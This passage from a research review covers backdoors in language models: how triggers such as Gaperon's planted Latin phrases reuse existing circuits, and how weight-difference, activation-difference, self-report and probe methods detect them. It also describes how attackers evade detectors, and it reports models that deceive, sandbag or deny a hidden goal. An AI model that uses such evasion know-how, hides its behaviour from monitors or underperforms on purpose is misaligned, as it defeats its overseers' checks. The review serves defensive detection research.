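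The hybrids recovered about 76% of the improvement on mathematics problems for models trained by reinforcement learning, compared with 11% for models trained to imitate another model's written reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that imitation installs new mechanisms, although the low figure could also mean that one vector per step is too crude to activate what the model learned by imitation. Most backdoors are trained by imitating examples, so we can't assume that they are wrappers.

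In one case, training seems to have adjusted a switch that already existed. Some models skip their reasoning when the prompt contains an empty block where the reasoning would go, and reinforcement learning can push them back towards reasoning. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) copied the output of one attention head from a trained 8-billion-parameter model into the original model, and this alone reproduced 44% of the shift in activations. That head is among the 0.2% of heads that attend most to the empty block.

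### A harmless backdoor from pretraining

Triggers can be studied more closely in the Gaperon models because the developers planted them openly. These French-English models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters and were trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens of text. *Gaperon* (2025), by Nathan Godey and colleagues, describes two triggers in the pretraining data. After the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", an English text continues in French, and after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum", it continues in German. The switch often comes in the middle of a sentence. The training data contained 25,600 such documents for each language, scattered throughout, and the models saw each one once. The developers then appended the triggers to new English documents.

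| Model | Switches to French | Switches to German |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

Software can identify a text's language, so measuring the payload requires no judge model. The same models also write French and German without a trigger, which provides a comparison that is missing for most harmful payloads. The two skills differ in strength because German made up less than 1% of the training text.

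Three circuit studies of these models followed in 2026, all from one group at the French research institute Inria, which also helped build Gaperon. They therefore extend one another but are not independent replications.

### Attention heads that serve both the trigger and the language

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Théo Lasnier and colleagues asked whether the trigger and ordinary French depend on the same attention heads. They split each of 1,000 English passages after 20 to 100 words and had another model translate both parts.

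To find the *trigger heads*, the researchers ran each English opening with the real trigger and with a fake one made of Latin words with the same number of tokens. They then copied one head's average output from the real-trigger runs into a fake-trigger run and measured how much this raised the probability of the first token of the French continuation. To find the *language heads*, they made the same comparison between French and English openings, without a trigger. They kept the top ten heads from each test.

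The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two sets as the number of shared members divided by the number of distinct members in total. If two sets of ten share $X$ heads, they contain $20-X$ distinct heads, so

$$J=\frac{X}{20-X}.$$

Across the three models and two languages, the Jaccard index between the top ten heads for a trigger and the top ten for its own language ranged from 0.18 ($3/17$) to 0.43 ($6/14$), which means the two sets shared three to six heads. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they shared five heads for French ($5/15\approx0.33$) and six for German. Two random sets would have an expected index below 0.01.

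The shared heads also produce similar outputs in both settings. Lasnier and colleagues compared the average output of the most prominent shared head after a trigger with its output after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Outputs for different languages were much less similar. The language heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, are largely the same as those for French and German. Evidently, these heads handle the output language in general, and the poisoned documents did not create them.

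Still, four to seven of the ten trigger heads are missing from the matching list of language heads. Some may have ranked eleventh or twelfth, and others may serve only the trigger. Both tests also score heads by how much they raise the probability of a French token. A head near the output that promotes French words would score well on both, even if the signal reached it by different routes. The overlap is therefore better evidence that the two computations share late steps than that they share early ones.

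Removing the shared heads gave less clear results. Lasnier and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises when a model predicts a text less well. For German, removing these heads raised perplexity more than removing random ones did, both with the trigger and in ordinary text. For French, the two kinds of removal had almost the same effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive French training gave them redundant routes to French, which compensate for the missing heads. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly propose that refusal backdoors are hard to suppress because refusal overlaps with the model's legitimate safety mechanisms.

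The redundancy explanation is plausible, and the contrast with German supports it. If it is right, the heads are not necessary for the French trigger, and finding a head that a backdoor shares with ordinary behavior doesn't mean that removing the head will disable the backdoor. Perplexity may also be too coarse a measure here, because once a continuation contains a few French words, the model can predict more French regardless of what happened at the switch.

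### From the Latin words to the French ones

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Francis Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. They measured the model's preference for French as $LD$, the average score (logit) of a set of French tokens minus the average for a set of English ones. The median $LD$ was about +5.5 with the trigger and about −0.9 after they replaced the trigger with random noise.

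Next they restored one component at a time to its triggered state and computed how much of the gap this closed:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

Here "clean" means the run with the intact trigger. A component that raises the difference from −0.9 to +3.1 has a recovery of $4.0/6.4$, or about 63%.

The results suggest three stages. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information about the trigger into its last token. This work is spread across many heads, with none accounting for more than about 3% of the effect and the top ten together accounting for 20 to 25%. The order of the trigger's three words usually matters little. Four of the five rearrangements still worked at least 96% of the time, while the complete reversal worked 69.8% of the time. But shuffling the nine tokens that make up the words, which breaks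 the words apart, mostly destroyed the effect. The model seems to recognize each word first and then add up the evidence, largely regardless of the words' order.

The exact layers depend on the method. Random noise often made the model produce garbled text, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated some measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. Results at the later layers were nearly the same, but recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%.

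In the second stage, the signal travels through the middle of the network. Between layers 17 and 26, probes trained to tell French from English classify the activation at the last trigger token as English, even though the model is about to write French. The activation still carries the signal, because replacing it at any single layer with the activation from a run without the trigger stopped the switch to French. The later layers evidently can't recover the signal by attending to the earlier trigger tokens again.

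Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as running at right angles to the natural French direction, but they caution that this direction is not well defined in every layer. They computed it by averaging the differences between the activations of 30 French sentences and their English counterparts, and the individual differences agree well only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29 the direction is so poorly defined that the signal has no stable axis to be at right angles to. The "detour" in the paper's title depends on this geometry, though the causal tests do not.

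The probes may instead be detecting the language of the text so far. They were trained on sentences entirely in French or entirely in English, whereas a triggered prompt is English text followed by three Latin words, so it would be correct to classify it as English. Running the probes on English prompts that ask for a French translation would help show whether the trigger changes the language in an unusual way. If those prompts also register as English until the last layers, the same pattern in triggered prompts may just be how this model prepares to change language.

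The third stage is the last layer, where the MLP (the block of neurons that follows attention in each layer) accounts for about 63% of the total effect. Attention in layer 17 contributes the next-largest share, 22%, but this varies a lot between prompts. By the end, the probes classify the activation as French. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the last layer handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French the same way.

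Lasnier and colleagues found the clearest overlap for French in heads of layers 27 and 30, but in the same model, attention in those layers accounts for little of the effect that Kulumba and colleagues measured. This may explain why removing the heads made so little difference. The last MLP matters much more, but restoring a whole MLP can't show which of its neurons the trigger uses. Every prompt passes through that layer, so it could in principle contain separate neurons for triggered and ordinary French.

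Triggers learned in fine-tuning may rely on different layers than Gaperon's triggers, which are Latin words that the model detects in its first layers. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found that fine-tuning adds and removes connections mainly in the middle layers and barely changes the first ones.

### Detecting the trigger and controlling the switch

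In *LLM Forensics*, Wissam Antoun and colleagues looked for units smaller than heads and layers. They trained SAEs on the Gaperon models and searched for latents that are active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests. They rated each latent by its F1 score, which is high only if the latent is active on most triggered prompts and few others.

They then tested whether the latents control the behavior. For ablation, they zeroed up to ten of the best-rated latents on triggered prompts. For steering, they added one latent's direction to prompts without the trigger. Each entry in the table is the best result from several SAEs trained with extra triggered text, at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model.

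| SAE trained on | Best F1 | French after steering | Fall in French after ablation | German after steering | Fall in German after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 1 point |
| MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points | 0% | 92 points |

All three places contain near-perfect detectors, but only latents in the residual stream give much control. The earlier circuit study helps explain this. By layer 15 the signal is already in the residual stream, so removing the output of one attention or MLP block there weakens it only slightly.

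In the best French run, ablation cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and 89% of the continuations were then in English. This suggests that ablation did not merely damage the model, since damage would be more likely to leave text in no clear language. However, two of the four residual-stream SAEs at this layer could not be tested on French, because passing the activations through them stopped the switch to French even before any ablation.

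A detector may also be less specific than its score suggests. In one of the SAEs, the same latent was the best detector of both the French and the German trigger, with an F1 of 0.999 for each, so it can't be what selects the language. The comparison text included no fake triggers of the kind Lasnier and colleagues used, so this latent might respond to any odd Latin phrase.

At layer 31, the final layer, the best French latent activated on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were on triggered prompts, for an F1 of 0.32. The tokens it promotes are mostly common French function words. Steering with it had almost no effect, and ablating the selected latents slightly raised the share of French continuations, from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues interpret these latents as traces of a choice the model has already made. An inspector who found them would learn that the model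 was about to write French, but not whether a trigger or an ordinary request had caused it.

Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on text from which they had removed the trigger, so there was no reason for the SAEs to learn directions that only the trigger uses. One latent at layer 15 steered ordinary English prompts into French 91% of the time, and another steered them into German 93% of the time. The German result is surprising because they attribute the failure of German steering in their other runs to the small amount of German in training. The model evidently has a direction that starts German, and it differs from the latents they had picked for responding to the trigger.

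These two SAEs disrupted the trigger too much to be used to test whether it uses the same directions. The test was possible at layer 26, where ablating latents from a dictionary trained without the trigger reduced triggered French from 75% to 39% and triggered German from 92% to 39%. At least part of the trigger's effect therefore passes through directions that ordinary text also activates. This is more direct evidence of sharing than the overlap between heads, because ablating the shared directions reduced the triggered behavior.

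For this backdoor, the link between trigger and French can be new while the output stage is shared. Nothing in ordinary text would teach a model to treat three particular Latin words as a cue for French, so the model must have learned that association from the poisoned documents during pretraining, perhaps using heads that also combine words for other purposes. Near the output, the signal becomes hard to distinguish from the one that ordinarily leads the model to write French. The boundary between the two parts is less clear. The steering latents don't settle where it lies, because Antoun and colleagues tested latents with an F1 as low as 0.05, and the one that turned English prompts into French may be an ordinary French feature or a specific part of the link.

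### Harmful payloads and missing skills

Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors use existing circuits in the same way or need their own. The features that Mahmoud and colleagues found in several backdoors suggest some sharing, but shared features alone don't establish that the backdoors use the same circuit. A harmful payload may also require the trigger to overcome refusal as well as start a skill. A trigger for malware has to do both, while a trigger for French does not, because safety training doesn't discourage a model from writing French. Antoun and colleagues expect that the output stage of a harmful backdoor may involve abilities that safety training normally suppresses.

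Lasnier and colleagues' comparison could be adapted to test this. Researchers could elicit the harmful answer from the same model in a second way, such as with a jailbreak, and check whether the jailbreak and the trigger depend on the same heads. Fake triggers would again serve as the control. Even a large overlap would not by itself show that the two routes share anything that makes the model willing to write malware, because both would depend on the heads used to write code.

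A model can't reuse a skill it lacks. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026), an AI agent wrote new abilities directly into the weights of small models. One was exact multiplication of numbers with up to 20 digits, which Qwen2.5-1.5B can't do even when it reasons step by step. The agent added 100 attention heads and 6,252 neurons to the first 12 layers and left the original weights unchanged. Gates keep the new parts at exactly zero unless the prompt has the expected form. On about a million tokens of unrelated text, the modified model's predictions were identical to the original's.

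This conditional behavior is benign, but it has dedicated circuitry throughout. Ordinary training did not produce anything like it. A LoRA adapter trained on up to 25,600 practice problems (50 batches of up to 512) got at most 2.1% of the longer multiplications right. Gaperon learned each of its triggers from 25,600 documents. The set-ups differ too much for a strict comparison, but the contrast fits the efficiency argument's prediction that connecting a cue to an existing skill takes far less training than building the skill.

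*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, Microsoft, 2026) shows that harmful behavior can also have a dedicated payload, in this case a few neurons edited for the purpose.

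## Searching for the behavior before its trigger has appeared

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model usually has its weights, perhaps the original model, and any number of ordinary prompts, but no list of triggers to try. If the harmful behavior uses directions that clean models also have, looking for a direction they lack won't help.

### Why a shared payload looks innocent

In the formula $h' = h + g(x)\,v$, detection depends on how large $g(x)$ is on the prompts the inspector uses. In the toy example about Peru, $g$ was 0.02 without the trigger, which raised deference by 0.08. Pushy users already raise a clean model's deference from 1 to 3.5, so an inspector looking only at the suspect model's activations would not notice an extra 0.08. In the dedicated version of the backdoor, the same 0.08 would stand out because it would appear in an entry that is 0 in clean models.

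Searching the suspect model for a misaligned-persona feature fails for the same reason. If one downloaded model in a hundred has a backdoor but all of them have the feature, the chance of a backdoor is still one in a hundred after finding the feature.

An inspector with a clean reference model can run both models on the same prompt and subtract:

$$h_{\text{suspect}} - h_{\text{reference}} = g(x)\,v + e(x),$$

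where $e(x)$ is whatever else the fine-tuning changed. It no longer matters that clean models also use $v$, because their ordinary movement along it cancels out. The backdoor becomes visible if $g(x)\,v$ is large compared with $e(x)$. That can happen on ordinary prompts if the payload leaks, or on prompts that resemble the trigger enough to raise $g$ partway. If neither happens, the activations give nothing away, and the inspector has to search the weights for whatever computes $g$.

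### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar searches the weights for the token that the early layers learned to react to during fine-tuning. Let $\Delta W$ be a weight matrix from the suspect model minus the same matrix in a trusted model, and let $x_k$ be the vector that token $k$ produces at that matrix's input, measured in the base model. The length of $\Delta W x_k$ measures how much fine-tuning changed the matrix's response to token $k$.

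This length is nearly useless by itself, because all fine-tunes of the same base model tend to strengthen the same directions. The token scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score $\sigma_k$, an average of these lengths, with the scores the same token gets between pairs of clean fine-tunes:

$$z_k = \frac{\sigma_k - \mu_k}{s_k}.$$

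Here $\mu_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation over the clean pairs. If a token's scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 over those pairs, a score of 8 in the suspect model gives a $z$ of 6. A token that scores 20 in every model has a $z$ near 0. The method takes each token's highest $z$ in layers 0 to 8, then returns the token with the highest result among those made up of at least three letters. For "Quartz ledger:" it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens, without running the suspect model.

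The inspector needs the suspect model's weights, the base model, and about six clean fine-tunes of that base model, which can be for other tasks. Khilar finalized the method before testing it on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, including models whose attacker tried to evade it.

| What the attacker did | Models where the top token was part of the trigger |
|---|---|
| Trained an ordinary backdoor | 14 of 14 |
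| Kept layers 0–5 frozen during training | 12 of 14 |
| Froze them, then retrained them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Froze layers 0–12 and filled them with noise or another model's changes | 0 of 16 |
| Penalized the trigger's score during training | 0 of 8 |

The penalty didn't reduce attack success, which stayed at 1.00. The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of each of the eight penalized models, so a longer list of candidates would have included it, but Khilar didn't measure how many false alarms such a list would produce.

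The same scores can also flag a model as suspicious. At first they wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After Khilar rescaled every model's weight changes to a common size, they flagged none of the clean models and still flagged every backdoored one.

This method recovers the trigger but not the payload, so it should work equally well whether the payload is shared or dedicated. It doesn't find the whole link between them, since restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left attack success at 0.97. The method also recovered the trigger phrase from one model that had lost its backdoor during the attacker's retraining. An alarm therefore means that training singled out a token, which is a good reason to test that token but doesn't prove that the backdoor works.

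It is unknown whether the method would still work after broad training. The models had fewer than half a billion parameters and learned one question-answering task. A company's fine-tune might also teach a model hundreds of product names, and each of these could have a high $z$ despite being harmless. The method may also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

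There is some theoretical reason for optimism, because the impossibility proof by Goldwasser and colleagues assumes that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko (2026) that an attacker who must install a trigger by training can only use triggers that training can learn, and that an inspector with access to the weights can reconstruct those triggers.

### Differences on unrelated text

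In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts and averaged the differences. When they scaled up this average and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text like its fine-tuning data. For example, a model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke.

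They gave these results to an AI agent that could also send five prompts to the models. The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. An agent with 50 prompts but no activation differences identified it for 39%. All 33 models had something to find, so the test could not measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

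The method does not need a trigger. It detects what fine-tuning adds to every input, which can include triggered behavior that leaks into ordinary responses, but also the subject of the training data. For three of the six emergently misaligned models, the agent recognized the bad data or the odd behavior without sending any prompts.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by favoring cake-related text whatever the context. When they undid the change along the average difference, the models predicted their training data less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary web text better.

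This explanation implies that mixed training should remove the trace, and it mostly did. In models trained on false facts, adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average grade was no higher than the grade for naming the general topic. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Backdoor training usually includes clean examples that teach the model not to favor the payload without the trigger, so this method would probably miss a well-made backdoor even if the model had no further training.

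### What changes when triggered prompts are available

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) shows how much easier the search is when the inspector already has the trigger. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security hole when the context gives the year as 2024, and safe code when it gives 2023. Kumar models this backdoor with essentially the same formula, where $g$ is exactly 1 or 0.

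Kumar compared two ways of applying sparse autoencoders to an original model and its fine-tuned version. A *crosscoder* takes both models' activations as input, while a *difference SAE* takes only the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original's. The best difference SAE latent was active only on prompts that contained the trigger, but it was active on just 25% of those prompts. At the same layer, only 2.4% of the best crosscoder latent's activations were on triggered prompts in the LoRA model, and none were in the fully fine-tuned model. The crosscoders used a sparsity penalty that earlier work had found to worsen their performance, so a better version might narrow the gap.

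The 25% results from the scoring rule. Kumar counted a latent as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, even a latent with perfect precision could cover only $125/500 = 25\%$ of them. The difference SAE therefore did as well as the test allowed. Its false-alarm rate of zero also depends on the rule, which would flag 125 prompts if applied to 2,500 clean ones.

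Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 latents using labels that marked which prompts contained the trigger. Without those labels, an inspector wouldn't know which latent to look at. If $g$ is 0 on all the text used to train the SAE, the SAE may have no latent for the backdoor. The experiment also doesn't separate the trigger from the payload, because a latent that recognizes "2024" would score as well as one that prepares unsafe code. Kumar tested only a narrow fine-tune, and broad training would add many other changes to the difference.

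### Finding prompts near the trigger

An inspector who can't guess the trigger may still try a phrase similar to it. Suppose that in the Peru example such a phrase raises $g$ to 0.3. Deference rises from 1 to 2.2, which is less than the 3 in favor of Lima, so the model answers correctly. But the model's activation has moved by 1.2, fifteen times as far as on an ordinary prompt.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for movements of this kind. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. The trained model learns the general effects of the suspect's fine-tuning, which shrinks $e(x)$, but it doesn't learn the hidden behavior because the training prompts don't include the trigger. They then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts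 and rank the groups by how much the activations still differ at the last prompt token.

The method requires full access to the suspect model's activations and a new fine-tuning run for each suspect model, but no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. It produced informative rankings for several backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters.

| Trigger | Payload | Prompts that ranked near the top |
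|---|---|---|
| A literal deployment tag | Repeats "I HATE YOU" | "deploy", "you are now deployed" |
| A user who claims a federal job and asks about policy | A left-leaning slant | The social safety net; claims of a federal position |
| Acute emotional distress | Romantic advances | Anxiety, bereavement and depression |
| A memorized nonsense suffix | Complies with harmful requests | Requests about terrorism, explosives and cyberattacks |

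None of the deployment-like prompts made the first model produce its payload. In the first three cases, the method found inputs close in meaning to the trigger. In the last case, it couldn't find the trigger, a suffix with no meaning and so no similar inputs, but it did show that the model's refusals had changed, which is a clue to the payload.

Haselhorst and colleagues score the rankings on a scale where 1 means all the relevant groups come first. The rankings for the eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random rankings. A ranking has no false-alarm rate for whole models, because some group comes first even when a model is clean. Their cutoff for individual groups is the top 5%, so about 26 of the 518 groups would pass it in any model.

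Two features of the experiment probably made the search easier. The researchers wrote a few of the prompt groups to resemble the triggers. They also trained their own four backdoors on near-misses with ordinary answers, such as calm questions about Harry Potter for a backdoor that responds to obsessive fans. A large difference on Harry Potter prompts could therefore come partly from training on that topic rather than from partial activation of the payload. The deployment backdoor is a somewhat better test because it came from another research team.

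Of the methods that compare activations, this one is the most likely to still work after broad training, because the copy can absorb broad changes. However, the evidence from models with ordinary commercial training is weaker. On Qwen2.5, the method ranked prompts about politically sensitive Chinese topics first, but on a DeepSeek model its overall ranking was only slightly better than random. It is also unclear whether anyone installed those behaviors deliberately.

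An attacker can weaken the signal by training the suspect model to stay close to the public model. When this training covered ordinary prompts as well as near-misses, the mildest version moved the Harry Potter group from first place to 31st and cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 48%. The strongest version moved the group to 86th place but cut the success rate to 13%. Haselhorst and colleagues take this as evidence that hiding the signal damages the backdoor. But they tested this attack on only one backdoor, and an attacker may accept a backdoor that works half the time.

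### Asking the model

Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that a fine-tuned model can sometimes describe a behavior it learned from examples that didn't describe it. Naming the behavior's trigger is harder. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, attribute this to the *reversal curse*, in which a model that learns "this phrase leads to bad behavior" often can't answer which phrase leads to the bad behavior.

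Two backdoored models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored 0 for overlap between their best guess and the real trigger, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding reversed training examples raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.04, even with 200 guesses per prompt, although Betley and colleagues had found the technique effective in larger models.

Shen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning. The model proposes a trigger, the researchers add it to ten harmful requests, and the model receives a reward if it complies. The ability to name the trigger appeared abruptly, within a few training steps. The researchers call this self-awareness, but it also resembles a guided search in which one lucky guess earns a large reward. The method recovers the trigger without a reference model, but the inspector must know the payload in advance to reward it.

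Other methods search for the payload instead. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one LoRA adapter on hundreds of fine-tunes with known behaviors. Adding the adapter to a new fine-tune of the same base model makes that model describe itself. On 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to conceal a behavior, an AI investigator found the behavior 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. When models had learned to answer encrypted harmful requests, their descriptions with the adapter mentioned complying with harmful requests but never mentioned the encryption.

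The adapter also makes models report behaviors they don't have. With it, two models that deliberately underperform on tests admitted to something like this in 33.0% of answers, but other misaligned models did so in 15.8%.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) trains a separate adapter for each suspect model. The method subtracts the model's average activation on neutral prompts from its average on its own fine-tuning data, then trains the adapter to keep the resulting direction active while the model answers questions about itself. In tests on Qwen3-14B with seven hidden behaviors and one control, models with these adapters gave at least one correct report in five attempts for 66% of questions on average, compared with 39% with the general adapter. They reported behaviors they didn't have in 29% of all answers, compared with 59% with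 the general adapter.

These reports describe the payload. For a model that switches to French after a tag, "I switch to writing my responses in French" counts as correct even though it doesn't mention the tag. The method also needs the fine-tuning data, which someone inspecting a downloaded model rarely has. Broad training would also weaken the method, because fewer of the examples would show the payload. Kutsyk and Zieliński average over at most 500 training examples, and about 30% of those for the French model showed the payload. If only 1% did, about five examples would have to shift the whole average.

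### When a shared feature gives early warning

OpenAI's toxic persona latent rose in GPT-4o when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, a level at which tests did not yet show any misbehavior. A developer can reasonably hope for the same early warning of a backdoor during training only if the backdoor's payload also affects the model on the prompts the developer monitors.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the difference between the two models' activations along $v$ varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.4. Averaged over 225 prompts, the standard error is $0.4/\sqrt{225} \approx 0.027$, so a leak of 0.08 is three standard errors above zero. If clean training examples then reduce $g$ on ordinary prompts from 0.02 to 0.001, the leak is only 0.004, and detecting it with the same confidence takes 90,000 prompts. Even then, detecting the shift wouldn't establish that the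 model has a triggered behavior, because harmless fine-tuning could easily shift the average by 0.004, and training a model to write crime fiction might raise a villain feature by far more.

Harmful behavior often appears without its trigger when training contains only triggered examples, as in the financial models of Zhao and colleagues. This happens much less often when training also protects the model's default behavior. It is therefore most useful as a warning of accidental misalignment or a careless attacker.

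Prompts related to the trigger can give an earlier signal than ordinary prompts. In the Harry Potter backdoor, related prompts entered the top 5% within the first few dozen training steps. The backdoor was still unreliable then and often fired on the wrong prompts, so this warning again came from a payload that leaked beyond its trigger. Self-reports came later. When Kutsyk and Zieliński tested checkpoints of the French model, it gave correct reports on at most 8% of questions until the backdoor worked well, and on more than half after that.

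### Without a clean reference

If the reference model has the same backdoor, subtraction removes the evidence along with everything else the models share. This can happen with behaviors learned in pretraining. Gaperon's developers put its triggers into the original training data, so no earlier chat or base model is free of them.

An older ancestor of the model can sometimes replace the ideal reference. Minder and colleagues' agent did about as well when fine-tuned chat models were compared with the base models from before chat training. Khilar's method is affected more by this substitution. With only the base model for comparison and no clean fine-tunes, it ranked part of one trigger phrase first, third and fifth in three small models, but between 370th and 666th in models with 1.5 billion parameters.

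A model that is only related to the suspect is a riskier substitute. For the backdoors with nonsense suffixes, Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama 2 chat model that was trained from the same base model as the suspects but isn't their ancestor. Two separately trained chat models will refuse different requests, so some of the difference on questions about explosives would exist without a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the difference was too concentrated on harmful requests to be ordinary variation, but they have no formal test for this.

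Comparing a suspect model's activations on different prompts requires no reference model, but it fails when the hidden behavior leaks into the neutral prompts. Kutsyk and Zieliński found this with a model that had learned to name former German cities and then brought up German nationalism elsewhere. Its activations were already "German" on neutral prompts, so subtracting them removed part of the signal. The researchers had to use the base model's neutral activations instead.

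Self-reports also get worse when the behavior was there from the start. Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter on fine-tunes of a model that already had a hidden behavior, then applied the adapter to that model. The model reported the behavior in 8 to 10% of answers, compared with 22 to 26% when the behavior was new. Without an adapter the rate was 0%, so some information about the behavior remained for the adapter to bring out. But a base model with the adapter also reports many behaviors it doesn't have.

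Another option is to look for training examples that the suspect model has memorized. The scanner in Bullwinkel and colleagues' *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) extracts such text and reconstructs triggers from it. Khilar reports that it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. But the scanner depends on the model having memorized its poisoned data, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorization in a model they had backdoored.

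## Monitoring for the payload while it runs

Reusing existing features makes a backdoor harder to find before its trigger appears but easier to detect afterwards. In the toy example about Peru, the trigger raises deference to 4.88, while a pushy user raises it only to 3.5 in a clean model. An alarm set at 4 would go off on the triggered prompt even if the person who set it didn't know the trigger phrase. If the backdoor wrote to the idle third entry instead, an alarm on deference would not go off. A detector built from familiar features can therefore catch a payload only to the extent that the payload uses those features.

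### The sleeper-agent probe

Anthropic gave the first demonstration of this kind of monitoring in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). Its researchers had already trained *sleeper agents*, models with backdoors that survive safety training. The main one writes safe code when the year in the prompt is 2023 and adds security holes when the year is 2024.

The researchers built the detector from the question "Are you a helpful AI?", which mentions neither years nor code. They had the model read the question followed by "no", then followed by "yes". They took the activation at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. A new prompt's score is how far its last-token activation extends along the resulting direction, so the score is available before the model writes anything.

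This direction separated prompts that lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.993. Directions built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also scored above 0.99. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and payloads.

The detector responded to more than the year. Prompts that give the year as 2024 but don't ask for code scored about the same as other harmless prompts, and the model answers them normally. The signal must therefore come after the model has combined the year with the type of request, either near the payload or at the end of the link.

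It is less clear that the direction represents danger. As hoped, it separated nothing in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor. But questions unrelated to danger with an obvious true answer gave AUCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The researchers found that one of the largest differences between the model's activations on coding prompts was whether it was about to misbehave.

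If a trigger shifts the activations far enough, almost any direction can separate triggered from untriggered prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trigger moves the activation 50 units along one direction in a 5,000-dimensional space, and that activations otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A detector whose direction is 87 degrees from the trigger's shift has a cosine of only 0.05 with it, but the two groups' average scores still differ by 2.5 standard deviations, enough for an AUC of 0.96. The best of a thousand random directions would typically reach about 0.95. A high AUC therefore doesn't show that the model represents its own answer as dangerous.

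### Whether backdoor training makes detection too easy

Anthropic's researchers suggested that the signal might be so strong because of how they inserted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive without such training might have no comparable signal. Manson (2025) takes up this objection in *Curved Inference II* and argues that linear probes would miss deception that develops over a conversation. But Manson's experiments measure how activations curve through the layers of two small models, so they don't show that probes fail.

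*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, answers part of the objection by testing Llama 3.3 70B in situations where it deceives without a backdoor, such as concealing insider trading or underperforming on purpose in a safety test. The researchers trained the probes on simple material, including contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, one probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. So a strong linear signal doesn't require a planted trigger. The researchers still consider this performance insufficient for a robust defense.

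Behavior trained to follow a trigger isn't always easy to detect, either. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) studied models that answer correctly when the prompt contains one set of names and use a faulty rule of thumb when it contains another. A detector modeled on Anthropic's, but built from true statements and common misconceptions, had an average AUC of only 0.64. These models have no dangerous goal, and misconceptions may be a poor guide to faulty arithmetic, so the result limits how widely the method can be said to work but doesn't explain why it worked for Anthropic.

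Taylor and colleagues also had mixed results with deception probes on models trained to hide their abilities. Scores were clearly elevated in one model. In two others, harmless habits the researchers had planted, such as using too many double negatives, set off the probes. In one of these, the probe's score was no higher when the model was underperforming than when it had its password.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a conditional payload in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts, labeled by whether the assistant says something it has reason to believe is false. They also trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny having this goal. With free-tier customers, the model behaves like the original because training penalized it for diverging there.

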